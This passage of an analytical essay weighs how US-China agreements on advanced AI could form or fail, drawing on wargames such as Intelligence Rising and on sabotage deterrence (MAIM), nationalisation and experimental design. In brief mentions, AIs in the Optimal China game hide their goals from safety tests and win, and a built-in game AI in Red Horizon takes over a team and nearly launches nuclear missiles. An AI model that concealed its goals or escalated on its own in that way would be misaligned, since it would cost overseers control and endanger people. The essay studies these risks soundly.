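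Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows how far the other has got. A faster and more transparent race could be safer, in her view, because both sides would have the same expectations. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, arguing that speed itself is the danger because competitors who hurry neglect safety and security. Intelligence Rising provides some evidence against Kreps. Its technology tree shows every team which steps remain, although teams can hide their progress, and runners-up attack when they see that the leader is nearly there. Clear information can prevent an attack based on a mistake, but it can also lead a frightened government to think it must act now.

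### A promise of independence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a good outcome often requires an autonomy guarantee, a promise that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will leave other states their independence and form of government. The guarantee addresses the fear of losing these, which safety work does not. The leader also gives up less than it would in a pause, since it can keep working and even win, as long as it doesn't use its victory to rule over the others.

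The evidence for this conclusion has the same weakness as the evidence on treaties. Good outcomes were uncommon enough that a few cooperative groups could have produced both those outcomes and the guarantees. But the conclusion makes sense both in the game and outside it, because a runner-up that expects to keep its independence has less to gain from a desperate attack. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

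Some proposals for present-day policy come close to such a guarantee. RAND's *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) suggests that the United States explicitly reject absolute versions of victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. It also recommends that the two countries declare that they accept each other's nuclear deterrents. Mazarr would add that a country which gains new abilities from AI should show early, through restraint, that it won't use them to subjugate others. Actions probably matter more than declarations. Mueller warns that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and that they believe a government's actions when these contradict its words. China would find it hard to believe an American president who promised it independence while racing to get far ahead of it.

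### Who would enforce the promise?

Before the leader deploys its AI, it needs its rival's restraint and will promise a lot to get it. After deployment, if the AI is as powerful as both sides expect, the leader needs nothing from the rival, and no court or army can force the leader to keep its promises. The rival knows this in advance, so even a sincere promise may not prevent an attack. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

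Whether the runner-up should wait or attack depends partly on how much it trusts the winner's promise of independence. In an invented example, the runner-up values that independence at 40 and a return to an even race at 45. If it waits, it can expect 40 multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps the promise, since a broken promise leaves it with nothing. If it attacks, it can expect 45 multiplied by the chance of restoring an even race, minus what it expects to lose from the attack itself and any retaliation. It should wait when the first amount is at least as large as the second.

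| Attack | Chance of success | Cost | Expected value of attacking | Lowest trust at which the runner-up waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes | 40% | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Cyber sabotage | 40% | 1 | 17 | 43% |
| Cyber sabotage of a well-protected project | 10% | 1 | 3.5 | 9% |

A promise that would prevent a war may therefore be too weak to prevent sabotage, because the attacker loses little by trying it. The runner-up would also have to trust a less generous promise more. If the promised independence were worth only 20, the runner-up would have to be 85% sure of getting it before giving up the cyber operation in the second row.

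### Nuclear weapons as a guarantee

The runner-up may not depend entirely on the winner's goodwill if nuclear powers can still destroy each other after AGI, as James Fearon expects in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power that has positioned its forces well, an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them in one extremely complex operation that it could never rehearse. The defender can move its launchers at random, use decoys and disconnect critical systems from networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also casts doubt on whether an early artificial superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner reacted.

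If nuclear weapons assure the runner-up of at least 25, whatever the winner does and whether or not an attack succeeds, missile strikes are no longer worthwhile, even if the runner-up has no trust in the winner's promise. A strike would set it back 10 for a 40% chance of moving from 25 to 45, an average gain of only 8. Cyber sabotage would set it back 1 for the same chance, so it is still worthwhile unless the runner-up thinks there is about an even chance that the winner will keep its word. Nuclear deterrence may therefore prevent the most harmful attacks but not the small, deniable ones.

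Fearon is less certain about dangers that involve no invasion. Nuclear weapons would be no help against an AI that could quickly make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He regards such an AI as fanciful and expects more division and mistrust instead. A government may also attack because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail. Brundage warns in the same collection that a government in this position might feel an "imperative to strike first". If Fearon is right about the technology, persuading both governments that he is right would remove one motive for war with little sacrifice.

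### Building the promise into the AI

Another remedy is to build the limits into the AI itself, under joint oversight, before anyone deploys it. The two governments would agree on what the system must refuse to do, such as helping to overthrow a foreign government or disable its nuclear forces. Engineers from both countries would follow the training, test the finished model and register its exact contents, and neither side could change it without the other. If this worked, the agreement would hold even after the runner-up had lost the power to enforce it, because the winner's AI would refuse to help break it.

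Each step could fail. Engineers would have to establish what the AI will do in situations that no test can reproduce, and in Optimal China the companies' safety tests failed to reveal their AIs' goals. The winner could also train a second system without the limits, so joint oversight would need a way to find hidden data centres. Giving the runner-up's engineers closer access to the model would also make it easier for them to steal it. A leader that is months ahead may consider these concessions too great, but it would have to accept something similar to reassure its rival.

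Negotiators could also try to avoid a point where one side no longer needs the other. Mueller notes that rewards work best when the benefits are continuous, depend on good behaviour and leave little incentive to renege. The two sides might deploy new AI systems in small steps, with each allowed to take the next step only if it had kept its promises after the last one. This works while each side can still hurt or help the other, but it fails if a step turns out to be much larger than anyone expected.

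Third parties can help a little to prevent an attack. Mueller suggests that even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if Beijing thought America's allies would moderate American behaviour. The allies would need a real share of control, because a partner that only receives the AI's benefits can't stop the country that runs it.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the runner-up's readiness to attack as a deterrent. In their view, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this should keep it from trying. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying infrastructure. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk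 of Superintelligent AI*, they write that they expect MAIM to become the default as governments recognise the possibility. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other outsiders, and remaining competitive.

MAIM has one clear advantage over an autonomy guarantee: states don't have to trust the winner, because the threat of sabotage is meant to stop anyone from winning. Whether it would work depends on how reliable the sabotage is, and the more valuable superintelligence looks, the more reliable it has to be. In the earlier example, a state gets 3 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. If successful sabotage left the racer with nothing, the state would hold back as long as sabotage had at least a 40% chance of working. If racing alone were worth 21, that chance would have to be at least 86%.

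Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat of attack could be reliable at all. They argue that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold that would call for one. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Each side would also watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

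AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticizes one link in this chain. It argues that MAIM requires reliable observation of a rival's progress, which is harder than its proposers acknowledge. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* disputes the proposers' argument, which starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. By contrast, IAPS argues that if the last stage of AI development takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, but IAPS thinks this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

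The games partly support the critics. In Intelligence Rising, runners-up attack, but leaders keep moving toward deployment. In Optimal China, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute and the AIs still won. The critics also get support from Root's formal model, in which the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition fiercer and less stable. These are imperfect tests of MAIM, because its proposers want governments to announce the threat beforehand, whereas a leader in a game may not expect the attack. A fairer test would let the runner-up declare in the first turn what it will sabotage and when, then compare how many leaders stop with and without that declaration.

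### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development and would coordinate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing, so that neither fell decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and AI industry hard to cripple by dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing to run essential services during disruptions.

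Mazarr argues that this is closer to what kept the nuclear peace than MAIM is. During the Cold War, each side knew that the other could retaliate after any first strike, so striking first was pointless. MAIM would instead require each side to stay ready to strike first.

The main disagreement is over how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, and he expects many of its benefits to take years to turn into factories, medicines or weapons. If so, no single moment would give one country absolute power or make the other desperate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more worried about a rapid change. Intelligence Rising can't settle this, because its designers built a final stage into the technology tree and made the winner's advantage depend on reaching it.

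Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry more robust and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster however the race goes. They don't present this as a way to win or to slow AI down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that winning may matter less than governments think, because countries compete in the long run on their gains from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages these risks well could therefore overtake one that built the best system first. A government that believed this would fear second place less and have less reason to attack.

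In the invented example, resilience that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 40% to 10% also lowered the trust the runner-up needed in order not to attack, from 43% to 9%. It did so only by making an attack less likely to work, and the runner-up is still as afraid of what the leader would do after winning. The runner-up also loses bargaining power, because a leader who can't be stopped has less reason to offer a guarantee. Protecting the leader's data centres also doesn't make the AI inside them any safer.

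Protecting everything is also expensive, and Mueller observes that protecting only some targets gains little if the attacker can choose to strike the others. The targets include data centres, power stations, chip factories and individual researchers. Some methods of protection conflict with other ways of preventing war. A state can't hide its data centres from missiles and still show them to inspectors. It also can't make them invulnerable if it wants to reassure its rival by deliberately leaving them exposed, an idea that Mueller takes from Hendrycks and his co-authors. Mueller adds that leaving them exposed would be difficult in the United States anyway, because the industry is so large and belongs to several private companies.

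Threats of retaliation could also prevent some attacks. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals and armed forces already discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but a small or ambiguous attack might bring no response. Retaliating in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it could accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. Explicit red lines make a threat more believable, but they also show an attacker how far it can safely go. Threats have little effect on an attacker that expects to remain anonymous.

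### When a computer crash looks like an attack

Uncertainty about who caused an incident can also turn an accident into a crisis. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes the 2018 run of Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior leaders in which up to 70 people play the United States, China, Russia and NATO. The American commanders were relaxed because negotiations with China and Russia were under way. Then the screen showing their forces went blank. They wondered if the internet connection had failed, if this was a cyberattack, and if China was making a move.

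The exercise software had crashed, and its built-in AI had taken over the American side with the goal of winning. When the system came back, the screen showed American nuclear missiles fifty seconds from launching at Russia and China. The players asked one another how they could signal that it was an error. A staff member cancelled every launch by hand with about five seconds left. The other three teams learned of it only in the final debrief.

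This was one accident in a game that was not about AI agreements, so it is weak evidence of how often such accidents would happen. But it shows two ways a technical failure can endanger negotiations. The Americans could have blamed China for the blank screen and retaliated. If the launch had gone ahead, China and Russia would have seen an attack during talks, and the Americans had prepared no way to tell them it was a mistake.

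Secret sabotage would make such confusion more common. Large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a saboteur would want the damage to look like one of these failures. A company whose training run collapsed during a pause negotiation might therefore suspect the other side even if the cause was a bug. Fearon sees a mild benefit in this doubt, because commanders who can't tell whether hackers have penetrated their systems may hesitate to start a complicated operation. But the same doubt is dangerous once something has gone wrong. Mueller considers the ability to trace cyberattacks desirable without reservation, because it helps deter real attackers and, unlike new missiles, threatens nobody. Either government could develop this ability without the other's agreement.

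## Companies, elections and state control within each bloc

A government can keep a promise about AI development only if it can make its own companies comply. In the Singapore game, the US government promised that Alphabet would stop advancing AI capabilities, but Alphabet then openly tried to build human-level AI. Before signing, each side therefore has to judge whether the other government means its promise, whether it controls its companies, and whether the next government will keep the promise.

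### What company teams do about safety

Company players in Intelligence Rising talk about safety a lot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these players use the negotiations to persuade their own government and the rival bloc's that AI matters and could be dangerous. Some also put research capacity into safety projects or set up a joint safety organisation with a government. But companies trying to reach radically transformative AI put most of their capacity into basic research, and either ignore safety until the last moment or try to get governments to share the cost.

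Another possible reason, besides hypocrisy, is free-riding. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and reduces the shared danger by an amount worth 6 to each of the four teams. The project is worth 24 in total, but a team that pays for it alone loses 4. If all four share the cost, each pays 2.5 and gains 3.5. Each would gain even more if the other three paid, so every team has a reason to praise the project and wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think safety arrangements are worth having even if some parties free-ride, as long as somebody pays.

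When a team is ready to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator nearly always asks whether it wants to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait in any of the 43 games. If the facilitators asked in 40 of them, this would suggest that teams playing under these rules wait less than about 7% of the time.

The rules make waiting unattractive, however. Suppose two companies are ready to deploy on the last turn and each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one unsafe system is deployed is 51% if both companies deploy and 30% if only one does. But the company that waits may have no later turn in which to deploy, so it gives up its chance of winning. A real company that waited would still have customers and could deploy the next year. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after a series of hacks by AI agents (Fortune, 2026), but Axios' *AI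 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes leading companies weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause.

Many of the players already knew about the risks, so ignorance probably doesn't explain what the company teams do. The facilitators came to believe that informing and lobbying companies isn't enough, and that somebody has to change the companies' incentives. But the players may also have been acting out their idea of a reckless company. The facilitators say players portray companies as less responsible than either government, especially in the endgame.

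Some groups agreed to pause before the last stage of research, and those games often ended better. Players are apparently more willing to leave a system unfinished than to hold back a finished one. A treaty that lets companies complete the system and decide about safety afterwards relies on them being willing to hold it back, which no team has done.

### Can companies agree among themselves?

The standard game has only one company team in each country, so it is a poor test of whether companies in the same country would agree to limits. Two American companies can't negotiate a limit unless the organisers add a team, which Axios says they can do when there are enough players. Otherwise the facilitator decides what the companies without a team do.

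Joint organisations, such as an American industry body for safety research, appear midway through many games. They share knowledge but don't necessarily limit anyone's speed. When all research is public, the companies almost always start to race, recruiting each other's staff and favouring projects that will let them do more research later.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents a formal model, suggests that safety research could speed up a race. If audits made this research more productive, companies would move faster because the risk was lower, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit. A voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold in the model.

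Another model gives more reason for hope about companies that act early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose whether to race or pause while safety research advances. The further the leader gets beyond what safety research can handle, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, but each further step adds less risk than the one before. If the annual risk were 10% times the square root of the number of steps beyond the safe level, the first step would add 10 percentage points and the tenth would add less than 2.

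This helps explain how companies behave in the model. Two equally advanced companies both pause if they are slightly beyond the safe level, and race if they are far beyond it. If one is ahead, it may stop at a certain distance and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the company behind always races. Racing can persist even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. Company teams in Intelligence Rising that leave safety until the end would therefore be negotiating at the worst time, when stopping would remove little of the danger they have already created.

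Exercises from 2025 and 2026 add little direct evidence. Lux Capital's games bring together the heads of several AI companies, but as competitors in a contest with China. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han more closely resembles a race between companies, though its participants had no agreement to sign. Participants who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later. Winners had usually taken more risks than losers, but the two players in a pair tended to behave alike. A separate test of players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices in the race.

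If companies behave in the same way, the first months of a pact are especially important, because one company's early breach could lead both to keep breaching it. But players who start with an unsafe move may simply be the sort who would have made unsafe moves anyway. Researchers could run many more races with AI models playing the companies, but Pham and colleagues warn against describing the models' moves as strategic or safety-aware before checking that the models understand the game.

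### Partnership, part-ownership and nationalisation

Governments in Intelligence Rising usually compete through their companies, which they support with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority of games, the two states eventually race each other directly, which often requires them to take control of a company first.

The American team has to bargain for that control. Companies usually want something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation, and they deceive their government much more often than Chinese companies do. By the late game, they can bargain from a strong position because their research capacity and cash match or exceed what the government can spend on AI. At that stage, the US team may form a public-private partnership or buy a majority stake in a company's AI division. It very rarely uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the facilitators believe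 could let it take over a company's operations.

These partnerships often leave the company to decide when to deploy the final system, while the government protects it with military force. This arrangement is poorly suited to a treaty, because the US government can defend the project against a Chinese attack but can't promise China that the project will stop. A majority stake might give the government the power to stop the project, but it would also give the government a financial interest in the company's success.

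In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the American company asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues found that the players also tended to favour acceleration. The players wanted a framework for dealing with such companies. To remove obstacles to faster progress, they often suggested public investment and looser energy rules, and considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A government could make this help conditional on the right to halt a project, but a partnership created only to overtake China would not include that right.

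In China the process is shorter. The government and company players, who already plan together by choice, often merge completely near the end. The rules also set an easier test for a takeover in China than in the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that China is generally better at organising safe development at home and attribute this largely to easier nationalisation. The designers wrote easier nationalisation into the rules, so the game's results can't confirm that it is easier in the real China.

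The facilitators conclude that nationalisation combined with an international agreement is the best solution to the coordination problem. One reason is that a government can keep its promise more easily if no independent company can break it. Nationalisation also leaves fewer parties that might cheat. In the earlier example of four teams with a 20% chance each of cheating, the chance of at least one breach falls from 59% to 36% if each government absorbs its company, leaving two teams, and the chance per team stays the same.

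The evidence is thin because few games had both nationalisation and an agreement, and deception destroyed some of those agreements too. The paper also uses "nationalisation" inconsistently, including public-private partnerships in one passage and excluding them in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit requires the state to own the company.

A government may need very little control over its AI companies to carry out a treaty. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state control as a range of powers, with seizure at the far end. An American government would probably begin by requiring companies to report on their models and computers. It could then demand a say over training runs and releases, and later move some development into secure facilities. It would formally nationalise the companies only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.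 A treaty requires a government to be able to detect and stop a forbidden training run, which it could do at the second step.

The Cairo Review also calls it mostly misleading to say that China can simply nationalise its AI companies. Beijing could compel them, but it already influences them through registration rules, procurement and access to compute, so it has less need to own them. A takeover might also drive away the researchers and slow the work that made a company valuable. If so, the game understates the drawbacks of Chinese nationalisation as well as making it too easy. In one example, taking over Baidu gives China a decisive advantage in cyber power.

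### The case against state control

Once a company is nationalised, it can no longer refuse the state's requests. American companies in the game sometimes refuse to develop autonomous weapons, although in quite a few games they agree in return for resources. A real dispute of this kind arose in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes the conflict as one over who decides what counts as safe and necessary. Nationalisation would give the government that decision, even if the company was right.

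As AI becomes more capable, control over AIs' instructions gives a few people more power. In the Optimal China game, about a fifth of the world's AIs ran under one American company's instructions at the start, and slightly more than half did at one point. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. A government that took over such a company would gain this power in addition to its army and police.

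Leaving the company independent is not a safe alternative, since its managers would hold the same power without having won an election. Players often refuse to believe that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this is a failure of imagination and point to the East India Company, a private firm that gained enormous power in the eighteenth century. How concentrated power becomes depends on whether courts, legislators or foreign inspectors can overrule whoever runs the system. The facilitators recommend that the United States prepare legal options for nationalisation early, with ample safeguards, so that a president doesn't have to improvise in a crisis.

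State control can also make the other side less willing to sign an agreement. When the US government moves closer to its AI companies, Chinese analysts see preparation for military use, and American analysts see the same in Chinese state control. The Cairo Review describes this mutual suspicion as the greatest danger. A government takeover meant to enforce restraint looks much like one meant to win the race, because both involve securing the data centres and restricting access to the models.

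Leaving companies alone can also alarm a rival. When neither government does much, American companies usually pull ahead, often without dealing with safety, and China sometimes responds violently. The players' reaction gives Washington some reason to intervene, but it matters whether it does so before or after reaching an agreement with Beijing. If Washington nationalises the companies first and offers a treaty later, Beijing may have to prepare for the worst in the meantime. If the two governments first agree on what each must be able to stop, and how the other can check, they can present new powers over companies as part of the deal.

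### Elections and broken promises

In Intelligence Rising, American elections take place every four years of game time, and dice partly decide the result. Players choose how much effort to put into the campaign, and in the turn before an election the American team sometimes uses its actions only to help its party win. If it used both policy actions on every campaign, it would have half its actions left for everything else, including a treaty.

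Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president is usually very disruptive. The new administration often abandons the previous strategy, other states can no longer rely on American agreements, and such games tend to end badly. A change late in the game can do more damage if AI has become a major political issue. These are the three facilitators' impressions of how people played the presidents, and they admit that even American players are not good at switching quickly from a president of one party to one of the other.

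The comparison between the parties has another weakness. The real president was a Democrat for all but the first few months of the period when the 43 games were played. If the games began with the president of the day, the first change of party was nearly always from Democrat to Republican. A change in the other direction could come only at a later election, when many games were almost over. The facilitators may therefore have seen an effect that any change of president would produce and associated it with Republicans.

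They also found that the damage depended on how players portrayed the new president. They interpret the variety of portrayals as a sign that nobody knows what a real Republican president would do, but it could equally reflect poor role-playing. In the Singapore game, the facilitator rather than the players judged that a populist president would probably keep the United States out of China's coalition.

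The risk that an election will end the treaty weakens deterrence whichever party wins. In the earlier example of a patient state, an 11% chance per year of being caught was enough to deter cheating. If every American election has a 50% chance of ending the treaty, with that risk spread evenly over the four years, the required chance rises to 32%, because a cheating state has less to lose when the treaty might end anyway. If each election has a 25% chance of ending it, the required chance is 19%. The calculation applies to both China and the United States, so an American election can weaken China's reason to comply even though China has no such election itself.

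Players portray China as more consistent than the United States, and usually as more responsible about safety. Some of this consistency comes from the games' design, because the published rules include no Chinese event comparable to an American election, such as a leadership succession struggle. Some may also arise because Westerners usually played China.

AI decides a presidential election in only a few games, near the end, so an agreement can collapse because voters were unhappy about something else. Even without an election, governments in some games take strong action on safety early and then turn to other goals. The facilitators suspect that only an accident would get their attention back.

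## How far the results can be trusted

Much of the evidence about agreements in AI wargames, including how elections affect them, comes from the memories of the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising. They have watched many more of these negotiations than most people, but they could not measure how often something happened or what caused it. Some weaknesses in their evidence probably make agreements look more fragile than they are, and others make them look easier to reach.

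### What three facilitators remember

The facilitators had forms for only 17 of the 43 games and reports to clients for about a quarter, so they relied on memory alone for many sessions. A treaty that ends in a cyberattack is easier to remember than one that everybody keeps, so they probably remember agreements breaking more often than they did. For example, if players broke half of their treaties, and the facilitators recalled nine tenths of the broken ones but only half of the rest, broken treaties would make up nearly two thirds of those they remembered.

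The three facilitators' memories are not independent either. They exchanged lessons throughout those years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also ruled differently on some questions, such as how to resolve a nationalisation or how safe a finished system was, so the same treaty might have survived under one facilitator and failed under another. Even the number of games is slightly uncertain, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a group of 38 games but give 22 paid and 17 free sessions, which add up to 39.

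The facilitators also had no comparison group to show which conditions help players reach a deal. Few games produced one. The presence of a team that champions safety, one of the conditions they noticed, can't explain why those games succeeded, because they report that almost every game had at least one such team. How early a team starts championing safety may still matter.

The finding that cooperation leads to good outcomes comes partly from the game's rules. One unsafe system is enough for a bad ending, so each separate deployment adds risk. If each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, four separate deployments end badly 76% of the time, and one joint deployment does so 30% of the time. An agreement to build a single system would therefore improve the odds in this game even if the players learned nothing from each other. Cooperation may well reduce risk in reality too, but the game's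 results can't confirm this because the effect is built into the rules.

Two features of the game probably increase the number of breaches. The people who rule on each treaty also designed the game, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and they ask each team in private whether it will comply.

### Who played, and who didn't

The players were mostly young, educated and well-off Europeans and North Americans. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth in circles interested in AI and its risks. People who already fear an AI takeover should be more willing to pause than the average official. This difference alone would probably make real governments agree less often and cheat more than the players did.

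The format has the opposite effect. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't share. A president can let a crisis drift for months, but a player with two actions per turn will use them. Governments also have diplomats who can work on a text for years. Both differences should make attacks more common in games than in reality, and treaties rarer. Nobody knows whether the players' attitudes or the format matter more, so the number of treaties in the games can't be adjusted to give an estimate for real governments.

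Few of the players knew how the Chinese government makes decisions. Most were more comfortable playing Western leaders, but the facilitators doubt that confidence made a portrayal accurate, since even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI that does what its makers intend. This may be a good guess about Beijing's priorities, or the players may have been projecting their own Western worries about AI. If they were projecting, the games make China seem too easy to win over with arguments about safety and too willing to accept inspectors. The players may also have overlooked deals that China would accept for reasons Westerners don't think of, such as recognition as an equal.

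Better-informed games exist, but governments rarely publish them. The results of the White House sessions that Jake Sullivan described, for example, remain secret. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, much of the knowledge about wargaming stays inside the military universities and think tanks that use it. The public record therefore consists mainly of teaching games, RAND's exercises without a Chinese team, and a few sessions that journalists or players wrote about. A session that ends in human extinction makes a better article than one that ends in a workable treaty, so these accounts may make failure look more common than it is.

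### Two wargames run as experiments

Organisers can make their results more trustworthy by randomly assigning players to different conditions, as the organisers of two crisis games did, though neither game was about an AI agreement. With enough teams, random assignment spreads experience and temperament evenly across the conditions, so a difference in behaviour between them probably comes from the conditions themselves.

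*Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led Green State, which had promised to defend small Orange State against Purple State, a nuclear rival. Purple State's moves followed a script that became more aggressive in each of the three rounds, whatever the players did. Two groups of players received the same information, except that one group got an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government, while the other learned that this was unknown.

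In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. The group without the estimate talked more about contacting Purple State, and its members wanted both sides to understand each other's AI. CSIS also concludes that not knowing a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

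The first-round sample is too small to support CSIS's use of the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With about 15 people in each group, the difference between groups would have to be huge for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, for example if half of one group and more than nine tenths of the other chose a military response. The players also discussed their choices together, so 29 people provide less information than 29 separate games would. And the organisers varied what the players knew about Purple State's AI, not whether either side used it.

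Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had a much larger sample of 580 players in 115 teams, who played between May 2018 and May 2020. Sessions took place in the United States, Norway, Argentina, Thailand and online. About 71% of the players were American, and they ranged from students to a former head of state. Four to six people formed the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. The researchers varied two things:

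- whether the team could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system
- whether the neighbour could hack the team's own

This produced four kinds of team, including a control group with neither ability nor weakness. Each team wrote a response plan for a mild crisis, and most also wrote one for a severe crisis in which the neighbour had invaded. All teams chose from the same 16 actions, and their members filled in individual surveys afterwards. The game had no opponent or adjudicator, so every team faced the same situation.

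Teams whose command systems were vulnerable mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. Many scholars had predicted that such vulnerability would tempt a country to fire first. In the severe crisis, only teams that could hack their neighbour used nuclear weapons: 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves and 11% of those that were. That was about eight of the 97 teams. If the ability to hack made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all eight came from the half of the teams that had it.

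Other differences in the same study are less certain. In the mild crisis, about 40% of the teams that could hack their neighbour put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% of the rest. With fewer than 60 teams in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Schneider and colleagues also note that they deliberately made the hacking tool unrealistically powerful and that a contest between unequal countries might go differently.

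In the severe crisis, a little over 30% of the teams without a hacking tool put one in their plans anyway. Players bring their own beliefs about technology to a game, so if someone copied this design for a game about AI, a team might likewise rely on inspections that the organisers never provided.

Games like this one take more work than a questionnaire, but they seem to hold people's attention better. When the researchers presented the same scenario as a survey, 73% of respondents answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 97.5% of those who played the online game.

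### How to test what makes AI agreements form

Both experiments gained their control by removing the live opponent, and without one nobody can negotiate. An experiment on AI agreements would need at least two teams that can talk, a fixed starting position, and rulings that don't depend on who is facilitating. The organisers could then toss a coin for each game to decide each of three conditions:

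- **Verification:** a working inspectorate exists at the start, or the teams have to use their own actions to build one.
- **Warning time:** the last stage of AI research is six turns away, or two.
- **Leverage:** one country is far ahead, or the two are almost level.

The three conditions can be combined in eight ways. With ten groups for each combination, the organisers would run 80 games, and every game would count in all three comparisons. For example, they could compare 40 groups with inspectors to 40 without, with the other two conditions equally represented on both sides. If 20% of groups reached an agreement under one condition and 50% under the other, 40 groups on each side would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten players a game, the series would need 800 people, which is more than Schneider and colleagues recruited but still feasible.

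Inspectors may help only if there is enough time to set up inspections. Testing whether one condition changes the effect of another in this way usually takes about four times as many groups. The organisers would also have to write down in advance what counts as an agreement, and have people who don't know each group's conditions judge the transcripts. After the game, each team should say what inspections it believed were in place.

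The series would be a poor test of whether inspections make treaties last. If a third of the groups signed a treaty, there would be only about 27 treaties to compare. Inspections could also change which groups sign. Distrustful groups might sign only when inspectors are present and then be quicker to break the treaty. Treaties with inspectors might therefore break more often even if inspectors discourage cheating. A separate series in which every group starts with the same signed treaty would avoid this problem.

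A scripted rival would halve the number of players needed and put every team in the same situation. Researchers could use it to test which terms a team accepts at different levels of leverage, but not whether two sides would find those terms themselves, which most groups in the AI games fail to do.

Nobody seems to have published a game with human players that randomly varies verification, warning time or leverage in an AI agreement. The AI Futures organisers have changed which government is alarmed, but only one session of each version has been reported. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk in an abstract AI race with more than 300 people, but the game did not include a treaty.

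### Language models as players

Assembling 80 groups of busy people would take years, so some researchers use AI language models as players instead. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) notes that when the US military tried earlier computer models as players, the games became more "rational" but included more nuclear use.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a US-China crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game, playing it 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The more capable GPT-4 matched them on ten, and GPT-4o on nine. When the researchers had a model write out the discussion within a team, the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive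 sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

These models are now old, and the results are mainly useful as history. They still show that a rough match with human choices is not enough, because studying agreements depends on disputes within a team and differences between cautious and reckless leaders, and the simulations reproduced neither.

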